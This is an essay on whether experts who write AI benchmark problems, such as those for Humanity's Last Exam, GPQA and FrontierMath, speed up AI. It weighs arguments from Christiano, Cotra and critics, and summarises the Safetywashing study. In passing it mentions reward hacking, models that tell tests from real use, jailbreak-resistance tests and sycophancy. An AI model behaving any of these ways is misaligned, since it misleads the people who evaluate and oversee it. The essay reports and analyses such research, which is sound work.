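# Do experts who write AI benchmark problems speed up AI?

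## How experts write benchmark problems and where the problems go

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks hold a few hundred to a few thousand questions. A tester runs a model on all of them and publishes the percentage it got right. Developers quote these percentages when they release a model, and journalists, investors and governments use them to roughly gauge how fast AI is improving.

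Ordinary exam questions are now too easy to distinguish the leading AI models from one another. All of these models score above 90 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge that was a standard benchmark for years. Researchers call this saturation. To find questions that models still get wrong, benchmark makers now go to mathematicians, biologists, linguists and other specialists, who write or review problems, some for pay and some for free.

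People disagree about whether experts should write benchmark problems for AI. A hard problem with a checkable answer shows the public what a model can do, but a developer may be able to use the same problem to improve its model. The worry is acceleration, meaning that AI capabilities arrive earlier than they would have without the experts' problems.

### Answer keys, held-out sets and dangerous-capability tests

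Every benchmark needs an answer key, which is the set of correct answers, worked solutions or checking programs that a tester uses to mark a model's output. The key limits what an expert can ask. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives a model one attempt at each question and has a second model compare the answer with the key, allowing a small tolerance for numerical answers. This works much better for a number, a name or a letter than for a proof or an essay, so many expert-written questions have short answers even when the reasoning is long.

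Makers also have to decide who sees the answers. If questions and answers are on a public website, they can end up in the training data for a developer's next model, which may then recall answers it could not have worked out. This contamination inflates scores. The usual defense is a held-out set of problems or solutions, which the makers keep from developers to test models independently. A model that does much better on the public questions than on comparable held-out ones has probably memorized some of them. Arrangements vary. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while in First Proof mathematicians posed questions from their own unpublished research.

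Most benchmarks measure general capability, such as skill in mathematics, coding or science. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example with pathogens or cyberattacks. The questions can look alike, but developers use the scores differently. They can advertise a high score in mathematics, whereas a high score on a test of virology know-how is a reason to add safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes such a virology test among its checks for chemical and biological risk.

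The boundary is unclear in practice. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Fable 5 through its standard tests of general capability, Anthropic's safety filters diverted about 8 percent of the tasks, mostly science questions from general benchmarks, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

### One question's way into Humanity's Last Exam

One of those benchmarks was Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), made by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. The two organizations have documented their process in unusual detail. According to *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, the idea came from a conversation between Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Elon Musk, who thought the MMLU questions were too easy and wanted problems fit for a world-class expert. The public call for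 questions went out on September 16, 2024, according to the same article.

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the selection process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. One of the published sample questions is how many paired tendons a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

The contributor had to supply the question, the answer (here a single number), a detailed explanation of why it was right, the academic subject, and a name and affiliation. The question had to be original or a non-trivial synthesis of published work, and it had to have exactly one defensible answer that could not be found with a web search. The organizers refused open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything related to weapons of mass destruction.

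The organizers offered question writers a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Only 550 questions could win money, and the published exam has 2,500, so most accepted questions earned their writers co-authorship but no money.

Before a contributor could submit a question to HLE, the website gave it, without the answer, to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which were among the strongest models at the time. It also gave questions without an image to o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with an exact answer, such as the number of tendons in the hummingbird question, was rejected if any model got it right. For multiple-choice questions, the organizers allowed one model to answer correctly, since a model can guess the letter.

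Cesare Ardito, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, describes this stage from a contributor's perspective in the blog post *Humanity's last exam*. Ardito took part for the prizes and co-authorship, and liked that the website made it easy to try a question on five models in one browser tab. The two advanced models were tested only if the three basic ones had all failed. Ardito began with group theory problems that a good undergraduate could solve, and the models solved them too. Master's-level exercises mostly got past the basic models, but o1 answered them on the first attempt.

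Ardito finally defeated the models with questions on obscure mathematics. Ardito's doctorate was in modular representation theory, a field once described as "a very big deal for a very small number of people", and calculations that relied on its lesser-known theorems worked, though o1 still got many of them right. Ardito stresses that these questions were not necessarily harder than the master's-level ones, only less common. No question on Galois theory got through, although Ardito had expected the models to struggle with it. Ardito guesses that the training data contain plenty of Galois theory. Some of the models' correct answers were lucky, with reasoning that made no sense, so Ardito wrote variants in which the natural guess would be wrong. This worked once, and that question is one of Ardito's two in the final exam.

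So the filter selected for rare knowledge as well as difficulty. This comes from one contributor in one subject, but it fits the hummingbird bone question, which depends on a fact few people have had reason to know.

Questions that the models got wrong went to human reviewers with graduate degrees in the field. One to three reviewers first marked each question against a rubric and helped its writer tighten it. Organizers and expert reviewers then chose which questions to keep. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. About 6,000 of these remained candidates after review, and 2,500 are now in the public exam. The public questions come from nearly 1,000 contributors at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. Mathematics makes up 41 percent of them, and biology and medicine make up 11 percent.

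The first version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) had 3,000 questions, and the makers removed some as they found faults. They made the questions and answers publicly available to download. They also keep a private set to catch models that do suspiciously well on the public one, and they built a second private set from late submissions. The sizes of the private sets are unclear. The makers give only the size of the public set, while Texas A&M (2026) reported in a news story about its contributor Tung Nguyen that the team keeps most of the questions hidden.

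### From 3 percent to 68

The first scores were very low. GPT-4o answered 2.7 percent of the questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1 percent, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6 percent and o1 8.0 percent. This was partly because the makers had thrown out most of the questions those four models could answer. DeepSeek R1 is a fairer test, since it did not exist when Ardito and others were writing their questions, and it answered 8.5 percent of the questions without images correctly. The models were also badly overconfident. For most of them, stated confidence differed from real accuracy by more than 70 percentage points on the makers' measure.

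In the 2025 preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50 percent on the exam by the end of that year, and Ardito would have bet that the exam would not last past Christmas. In the version published in *Nature* in January 2026, the highest score was 25.3 percent, for GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later scored 56.8 percent from reasoning alone and 64.7 percent with web search and other tools, according to hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's figures, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. For the run with tools, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model appeared to have looked it up on one.

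The latest figures are for HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the same makers, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 68 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 64 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 60 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier 2.7 percent because the question set has changed, but that change could not plausibly explain the whole gap. The 68 percent figure may already be out of date, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9.

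Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78 percent on the reasoning half, but 58 and 50 percent on the knowledge half. Two years on, the best models still miss rare facts more often than anything else.

### What the prizes rewarded

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the contributor's answer key is wrong. When the key is wrong, the website marks the model's correct answer as a mistake and accepts the question as too difficult for AI. This kind of filter lets through nearly every question with a wrong key while removing most of the sound ones.

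To illustrate how strong the effect can be, suppose that the 70,000 attempts were all separate questions and that 4 percent of them, or 2,800, had a wrong key. If all 2,800 got past the models, they would make up more than a fifth of the 13,000 questions that reached human review. This could happen without contributors being careless or dishonest. But the prize and co-authorship both depended on the models failing, so a contributor who saw five models fail had little reason to go back and check the key.

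The review process was not set up to catch such errors. The makers acknowledge that they expected reviewers only to judge whether a question met the guidelines, not to verify each solution in full. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) gives the limit as five minutes per question.

In the summer of 2025, FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI agents for science, ran a literature-search agent called Crow on the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that have no image. Crow looked for published evidence for or against each official answer, and independent specialists also checked questions. Ríos reports that peer-reviewed work directly contradicted around 30 percent of the answers and supported around 50 percent, while the remaining 20 percent or so depended on how one read the question. FutureHouse put the contradicted share at 29 percent,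 give or take 3.7 points, and The Decoder reported that figure under the headline *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*.

An answer that conflicts with the literature is contestable but not necessarily wrong, because the literature is sometimes at fault. HLE's makers relied on this point in their reply. They had deliberately accepted questions based on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily look up. In several cases, they write, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed and that confirmed the answer key. They add that some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible of the listed options, while outside reviewers looked for proof of an open-ended answer.

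The makers also did a recount on a biology, chemistry and health subset, with several reviewers per question and a chance for the question's author to respond. Experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18 percent of the questions. The figure rose to 25 percent, close to FutureHouse's, when one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as faulty. The two sides therefore differ less about the questions than about how much dissent makes one faulty. For the whole exam, the makers estimate 15.4 percent, with a margin of about five points either way, from a sample of 200 questions that students from leading American universities solved in full. The process also continued until organizers, auditors and the question's own author agreed, and the author had a stake in the result.

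Scale AI offered rewards to people who reported serious errors in the exam, and the exam's makers removed questions whose answers a model with a search engine could easily find. They have also promised HLE-Rolling, a version that they will keep correcting and extending. Outside the team, FutureHouse released a smaller vetted set, and Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, systematically reviewed the exam and published a revision.

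GPQA, an earlier set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, paid its experts for their time. It cost about $120,000, with average pay of almost $100 an hour, according to an article by one of its makers on a site that NYU hosts. The budget allowed roughly half an hour to write each question, 15 minutes for each of two other experts in the field to answer it, and 20 minutes for each of three non-experts, though the non-experts spent more than 35 minutes per question. If the non-experts failed, that would suggest that a clever outsider could not simply look up the answer. The people checking the questions could earn large bonuses for answering correctly, which gave them a reason to find the true answer. On the full collection, the checking experts agreed with the question writer 65 percent of the time, or 74 percent once the makers set aside cases where a checker admitted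 a slip. For GPQA Diamond, the subset that most developers report, the makers kept a question only if both experts got it right, or if one did and the other had made a demonstrable mistake. The maker who wrote the article still expects some errors in Diamond.

A benchmark with errors can still be useful, as the same GPQA author explains. If experts agree on 74 percent of the answers, scores up to about 74 percent still measure knowledge of the subject. Above that, a model improves mainly by predicting the question writers' mistakes. By the same reasoning, the limit for HLE is near 85 percent for the public exam, based on its makers' estimate, and near 70 percent for chemistry and biology, based on FutureHouse's figure. Wrong answer keys matter now, though they mattered little when the best model scored 8 percent.

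### Four routes to harm

After an expert submits a problem, people other than the tester can use it. Critics of this work are concerned about four different uses, and a contributor may be worried about only one of them.

1. The problem can serve as training material, most directly through a verifiable reward, which is a training signal that a model receives when a program confirms that its answer is right. A developer could download HLE's 2,500 public questions, have a model attempt each one hundreds of times, and strengthen whatever reasoning led to an answer that matched the key.

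2. It can serve as a development metric, a score that a developer computes again and again while building a model, to choose between designs. A team with two candidate training methods could run both resulting models on HLE every week and keep the method that scores higher, without training on a single question.

3. The score can act as a signal that attracts investment. When OpenAI released a research agent in February 2025, Fortune (2025) carried the view of a research director at the investment firm ARK Invest that its achievements could come to look minuscule if later models conquered HLE as fast as earlier ones had conquered older tests.

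4. The problem can be dangerous information in itself, or what specialists call an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading something true. A virologist who writes a question about why a pathogen fails to grow in the laboratory, and attaches a worked solution, has written a piece of troubleshooting advice for anyone who gets hold of the key.

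## The case for contributing

The two main arguments for writing benchmark problems are both compatible with benchmarks speeding up AI. The first is that the public learns enough from the results to make up for the harm of some acceleration. The second, made mostly by mathematicians, is that specialists who write the problems can steer AI toward questions their field cares about. On this view, faster progress on a good mathematics problem is one of the benefits.

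### What outsiders learn from a score

Paul Christiano (2023) set out the first argument in a forum post, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He then ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team, ARC Evals (now a separate organization called METR), tested whether AI models were becoming capable enough to cause a catastrophe. At the team's request, he explained why it should publish more, including its test tasks as well as its results, and accounts of what models did well and badly.

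Christiano expected a better understanding of AI models to reduce risk in three ways. First, developers who underestimate their own models take too few precautions. How well a company should guard a model against theft, for example, depends on how much harm a stolen model could do. Second, governments respond to what AI can demonstrably do, and without a visible disaster they have little else to go on. Third, even a careful developer can make mistakes by wrongly assuming that a model can't tell a test from real use. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

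Developers read the same results, but Christiano thought they had the least to learn from them. People who work with language models every day already roughly know what the models can do, so a published score mostly informs outsiders, such as legislators. The companies most eager to scale up were also already pushing so hard that they were running short of computing power, money and trained researchers, so a little more enthusiasm wouldn't speed them up much.

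He was also skeptical that any one publication makes much difference to the pace of AI. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people independently discovered chain of thought, which means having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. He complained that when people name the things that speed up AI, the effects they claim often add up to far more than 100 percent of the variation.

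From all this, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times the harm from the acceleration. He gave no calculation, but he would have to be overestimating the ratio more than fivefold for publishing to do more harm than good.

The argument only partly covers an expert who writes problems. Christiano counted two ways information speeds up AI: people invest more when they realize how good the models are, and researchers work more effectively when they know where models fail. He did not count the effect of training models on the problems themselves. The benefits also depend on someone publishing the scores, because outsiders learn nothing when an expert writes problems for a developer's private use.

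### Trading a day now for half a day later

Christiano also thought acceleration did less harm than it seemed to, because it would slow later progress. His main example was language-model agents, programs that let a model pursue a goal in steps, such as searching the web and running code. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, and agents turned out to matter, a small extra investment could later produce a sudden jump. He called this an overhang. Improving agents in 2023 would speed up AI immediately, but would also leave fewer easy improvements to make later, when investment would be much larger.

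He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later on. He also guessed that a day later on is worth about two days now, because safety researchers will by then be able to study systems much closer to the dangerous ones, and governments will be paying more attention.

Let *g* be the number of days given back and *v* the value of a later day, measured in present days. The net effect of one day's acceleration is then

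*v* × *g* − 1.

With *g* = 0.5 and *v* = 2, this comes to zero, so the trade breaks even. Powerful AI still arrives half a day sooner overall, but the half day people regain later is worth as much as the full day they lost earlier, because each later day is worth twice as much.

Christiano was sympathetic to any value of *g* from 0 to 0.9, and he thought a later day might often be worth much more than two. The table adds a column in which a later day is worth four.

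| Days given back (*g*) | Net effect if a later day is worth 2 | Net effect if a later day is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If a later day is worth two earlier ones, the bottom of his range is a net loss of one day and the top is a net gain of 0.8 days. So even if everyone agrees on that value, his range allows for work on agents to be clearly bad or clearly good, and he described himself as ambivalent about it. If a later day is worth *v* earlier ones, the acceleration breaks even when it gives back 1/*v* of a day for each day lost. For anyone who thinks a later day is worth four, it has to give back only a quarter of a day.

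Christiano made the 5-to-10 estimate for information about AI in general, not for this trade. He thought that drawing more investment into AI as a whole was harmful, though less so than many people feared.

In a footnote that matters a good deal now, he added that the give-back must average zero across all kinds of AI progress, because speeding everything up by one day brings the future one day closer. The give-back is above zero in areas with little investment, since they can still expand easily, and below zero in areas with a lot.

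### How the 2023 premises have fared

One premise, that few people were working on agents, was true at the time. Ajeya Cotra, then a grantmaker in AI safety, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that very few people worked with agents in late 2023 and that only a couple of benchmarks for them had come out. The premise is false today, when coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code are among the leading developers' main products. By the logic of Christiano's footnote, the give-back for agents has shrunk and may well be negative. If it were −0.2, the formula would give −1.4, so a day of acceleration now would lose more than a day.

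The other premise was that agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. Christiano pictured a model taking one step at a time, with each step being one a person could read and would approve of. Since nobody would be training the agent to maximize a measurable result, he saw little danger of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. He thought agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. In the comments on the post, he guessed that training agents end to end, on the outcome of a whole task, would improve their performance marginally at best. Oliver Habryka, another commenter, expected developers to train agents this way and expected it to make a big difference.

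Habryka was right. METR (2026) notes that developers now train models extensively with verifiable rewards and that any task a program can grade can become a training environment. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and makes the FrontierMath benchmarks, found that progress on several measures of capability clearly sped up, starting at about the time developers released the first reasoning models in 2024, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The timing doesn't prove that the training method caused the change, but Epoch points out that tasks with checkable answers are natural targets for that method and that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

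This is a particular problem for evaluators. According to METR, making gradable tasks that don't overstate a model's real-world ability essentially requires building more realistic training environments than those developers have. Such tasks would therefore also be better training material, at least if a developer got hold of them. Christiano's list of downsides did not include this.

The broader case for measurement doesn't depend on either premise about agents. Habryka, who rejected that part of the post, still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good on balance. The case is weaker without the give-back. To illustrate roughly how much weaker with a made-up number, suppose Christiano's general estimate assumed a give-back of 0.3 days, which would put the harm from each day of acceleration at 0.4. Without the give-back, the harm would be 1, two and a half times as much,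 and the ratio of benefit to harm would fall from between 5 and 10 to between 2 and 4. Measurement would still do more good than harm if he was right about the benefits.

### Cotra's survey

Others shared Christiano's view. In 2023 Cotra was a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that funds AI safety research. She was preparing to offer grants for benchmarks for agents and for other ways of studying what language models can do in the real world. Before going ahead, she asked other people in the field whether offering them was a bad idea.

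Cotra worried about the unilateralist's curse. If many people can each take a risky step on their own, the most optimistic of them will probably take it, even when most of the others think it's a mistake. So she emailed 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. She tried to include academics, policy specialists, company employees and people associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI. She told them she expected the work to shorten timelines to superhuman AI. She thought two benefits outweighed that harm. The work could convince people that little time was left, if that was true, and it would enable a system that requires developers to take stronger precautions as their models become more capable.

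Cotra asked whether the funding call would be good or bad, leaving aside what else she could do with her time. Of the 30 people who replied, 11 answered "positive", 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, one leaned negative, and nobody chose "negative". Their first instincts were less settled, with 16 liking the idea and 11 feeling torn. Even "positive" was a modest commitment, because Cotra defined it as being about as confident as the person ever gets on disputed questions of AI strategy.

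A reader objected that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, had picked the sample herself, and had opened her email by saying she wanted to launch the program. The answers were also not anonymous.

The low response rate is the easiest problem to check. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, a bare majority of 25 out of 47 (53 percent) would still have been in favor.

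The lack of anonymity is harder to dismiss, since some of these people may have hoped for grants from Open Philanthropy. Still, support would fall to half of those who replied only if at least ten of the 25 favorable answers were insincere, and some respondents let Cotra publish their reservations under their own names. Nate Soares answered "no idea" and doubted that measurement would help. Habryka leaned positive but said it would be bad if a grant paid for a $5 million training run on game environments. But a respondent who had no idea could easily have answered "lean positive" out of politeness, and "lean positive" was the most common answer.

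The survey's most serious weakness is its sample. The respondents already worked on AI risk, many in the same professional circles as Cotra. One was Christiano, who is married to Cotra. She disclosed the marriage and made ARC Evals ineligible for the grants. The survey is good evidence that few established people in this field firmly opposed such benchmarks in 2023, even after hearing that the benchmarks would probably speed up AI. It is much weaker evidence that the respondents were right not to oppose them. They also answered before training with verifiable rewards became common, and some might answer differently today.

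Cotra went ahead with the call, which funded several agent benchmarks. By October 2025, when she recorded the interview with 80,000 Hours, she expected less from benchmarks alone. She did not think they would lead anyone to sound the alarm, because each one saturates and a harder one replaces it. Even a perfect score on every benchmark then in use would not have convinced her that a model could take over the world. She wanted evidence of how much AI was speeding up real work, above all inside AI companies. She still wanted companies to publish their best internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, because a powerful model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it.

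This reduces the benefit in Christiano's estimate but does not eliminate it. Cotra treats benchmark scores as a first warning, and someone still has to gather the evidence that would justify drastic action.

### Choosing the questions AI works on

The steering argument is that developers will look for hard problems with checkable answers anyway, and mathematicians can offer them ones worth solving. The contributor who wrote a question about a hummingbird's tendons for Humanity's Last Exam already knew the answer, so nobody learns anything new about hummingbirds when a model gets it right. But a correct solution to a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve is useful whoever finds it.

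*FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a benchmark of unsolved problems from Epoch AI, works on this principle. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and Epoch pays them to formulate each one and build a verifier, a program that can check a proposed solution even though nobody knows one yet. An editorial board of three mathematicians then judges how much a solution would matter. Of the four tiers Epoch sorts the problems into, even the lowest, "Moderately Interesting", requires that someone posed the problem at least ten years ago and that at least two independent teams have worked on it.

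The board members explain their reasons in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester hopes the collection will help guide AI toward mathematics that interests mathematicians. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wants colleagues to think about which of their favorite conjectures they could put into a checkable form, and he mainly hopes to get some interesting math out of the project. Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis, calls the benchmark "organic" rather than "synthetic" because a solution is both a research contribution and a test result. He advises mathematicians not to wait for AI companies to reach their areas. Epoch's stated aims are closer to Christiano's. It wants to tell important results from minor ones and to find out how often AI succeeds on a fixed list of problems.

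Contributors can get answers to questions they care about. Will Brian contributed the first problem on the list that AI solved, a conjecture about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. He and Paul Larson had published the conjecture in 2019 and had tried several times to prove it. Brian planned to write up the AI's solution for publication, possibly with further work based on its ideas, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*.

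Epoch later dropped the same problem from the benchmark because, in hindsight, it did not meet the minimum bar for notability, according to the change log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page. Brian still has his answer, but the episode shows how hard it is for experts to agree in advance on what is worth solving. Bloom predicts that every mathematician will find some problems on the list baffling, and Litt admits to not caring for a few.

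The need for a verifier restricts the choice of problems even more. A program can check an object that a model has constructed, but usually not an argument that no such object exists. Epoch AI acknowledges that this excludes very many important questions and tilts the collection toward combinatorics and number theory. Romik's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A disproof would have suited the format because a program could check a single counterexample, but a proof would not. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis with internal Claude models on November 20, 2026. Evidently, a developer can take an interest in such a famous problem without a benchmark. If experts can steer AI at all, they probably have more influence over problems that few people outside a specialty have heard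 of.

A newer benchmark avoids the need for constructions. Bloom runs a website that catalogs 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. For the benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he chose 68 problems he considered both significant and difficult from the 652 still unsolved. Models must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, so the benchmark can include general theorems. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and four other models solved none. With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

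Formalizing a proof in Lean can also take a lot of work. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance problem earlier in the year, the proof was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. A model can therefore find the right idea and still fail a benchmark like this because it lacks the budget to formalize the proof.

It's hard to show that any of these lists has changed what AI works on. In August 2026, a team made up of Claude and three people, one of them a researcher at Anthropic, found a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of plus and minus ones with 668 rows, any two of which match in exactly half their positions. Epoch AI had added the problem to its list in February, but mathematicians had been looking for this matrix long before that, and the team may have chosen it independently of the list.

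Developers can now also attempt open problems in bulk. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them in October 2026. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, although in July Romik had expected AI breakthroughs to lean heavily toward counterexamples for at least another year. The results covered 90 of the 500 problems ranked most important in mathematics, but AI models produced that ranking.

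When a company can try thousands of problems at once, a list of 50 or 68 has much less influence over which ones it tries. Mathematicians' judgment may matter more after the attempts. *Research profiles and the mathematical landscape* (2026) argues that mathematicians should help choose the questions because computation, energy and the time needed to check and understand a proof are all limited. Attempts that use little computation and energy ease only part of that shortage, because someone still has to read the results and decide which deserve attention.

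AI can also influence mathematics. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), which grew out of a workshop, warns that commercial interest can reorient the field and urges mathematicians to let their own values guide how they adopt the technology. Benchmarks could add to the pressure. A mathematician who wants a model's help has a reason to favor conjectures that a program can check, and may neglect others.

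Avigad (2026) argues in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that mathematicians should take ownership of AI and mold it to their own purposes, not just design benchmark problems for someone else's model to solve.

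## The case for declining

Avigad still wants mathematicians to work with AI. Other people want specialists to stop helping the companies that build it, for two different reasons. Some fear advanced AI and think a good benchmark mainly helps its builders. Others want to protect mathematics as a profession. Evidence that benchmarks lead to better laws might persuade the people who fear AI, but it would do little to persuade a mathematician who thinks the companies are wrecking the field.

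### Who uses the results

In early 2025 Charlie Steiner, who works on AI safety, asked on a discussion forum why anyone counts capability benchmarks as safety work. Knowing how well models do machine-learning research didn't help much with Steiner's own work, and it wasn't clear to Steiner what a legislator would do with the results. But Steiner thought someone building an AI to do that research would learn from them where the model needed to improve.

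The best reply was that a law restricting AI needs a threshold at which it starts to apply, and benchmark scores can supply one. Many policymakers doubt that AI will matter much, and they may accept a rule that takes effect only at a certain score because they don't expect models to reach it. Another participant wanted evidence to persuade skeptics in the technology industry who laugh off rapid progress, but admitted that a benchmark that convinces skeptics also convinces people who might then fund the developers. Others argued, much as Christiano had, that public benchmarks mostly inform outsiders, since developers already have plenty of their own. One of these defenders conceded that building capability benchmarks is probably not the most effective safety work.

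The reply about rules works only if someone writes the threshold into a rule. One participant suggested asking politicians and their staff in advance which result would change their minds, but another doubted that they could predict this. A few weeks later, Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks released another very hard test, EnigmaEval. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, saw no safety benefit in it. Elmore argued that lawmakers know too little about AI for a score to persuade them unless it comes with a policy and a way to enforce it. Jim Babcock answered that experts also need to know the current state of AI.

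Steiner made an exception for tests of bioweapons knowledge. A company that learns its model could help build a bioweapon has a commercial reason to fix the problem, so its use of the test also serves the public interest.

Another participant mentioned a harsher critic, Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture and had just given an interview to the podcast The Trajectory, *Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race*. In the participant's summary, Leahy argued that AI companies use the scientists who write evaluations to confuse the public about the harm, much as cigarette makers used cancer researchers. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* recounts how the tobacco industry spent decades producing research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking.

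The comparison fits some tests better than others. If a company cites a model's low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation as proof that the model is harmless, the scientists who wrote the test may have helped to reassure people wrongly. A general benchmark tends to have the opposite effect, because rising scores, such as those on Humanity's Last Exam, make AI look capable. If a company is using the scientists who wrote that kind of test, it is using them for advertising. A participant in the thread also objected that the evidence on smoking was far stronger than any evidence on AI risk.

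### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

Someone who agrees with Steiner might decide to write problems only for safety benchmarks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safetywashing* that the "safety" label is a poor guide. Several of them, including Hendrycks, worked at the Center for AI Safety, which later co-produced Humanity's Last Exam.

They began by giving each model a single capability score. They put its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU, into a table *B* with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescaled every column to the same average and spread. Then they found the weighted combination of columns on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component, or PC₁. The score is a model's row multiplied by those weights:

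capability score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

For the 26 chat models in the study, this one number accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in results. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. The researchers treated correlations below 40 percent as low.

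| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing right and wrong in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
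| TAP | Resisting prompts that an AI writes to get around safety training | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer could raise its scores on these just by training a bigger model, and then present the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. GPQA is on the list because its makers hoped it would support research on how people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. An expert who wrote a GPQA question for that reason still contributed to a test that developers now quote as a measure of capability.

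The researchers' standard for a high correlation was a little low. They noted that ordinary capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5 percent on average, but a benchmark should correlate more strongly with a combined score than with any single test. If the combined score captures 70.8 percent of the variation, a typical capability benchmark correlates with it at roughly the square root of 0.708, or 84 percent. QuALITY, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are still about as closely tied to capability as a capability benchmark would be. Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, had a correlation of 62.1 percent and looks more distinct from capability than the researchers suggested. The models also ranged from half a billion parameters to 70 billion and more, and many tests will rank models in the same order when their sizes differ that much. Among the leading models alone,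 the correlations could be much weaker.

None of this shows that a safety benchmark speeds up AI. A high correlation means that the score rises as models get more capable, whatever the cause. A benchmark like the sycophancy test is a better choice for a contributor worried about acceleration, because the more capable chat models did worse on it and a developer can't fix that by making the model bigger. WMDP also has a negative correlation, but only because the researchers counted dangerous knowledge as unsafe. More capable models answer more of its questions correctly, and nothing stops someone from training a model to do so. A person who had worked on WMDP was worried about this in Steiner's thread.

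A benchmark's correlation with capability can also depend on its scoring formula. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy on MMLU, because its formula also rewards correct answers. The other measure, which isolates the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of only 20.1 percent.

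Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found the same pattern in R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and says whether each is unsafe. They compared its scores with MMLU results for 20 models. The correlation was 71 percent for accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but 16 percent for the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe. The second correlation had been 85 percent when they had tested only nine models, which shows that small samples can be misleading. R-Judge's official score has a worse problem, because a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.690 out of 1, a higher score than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers.

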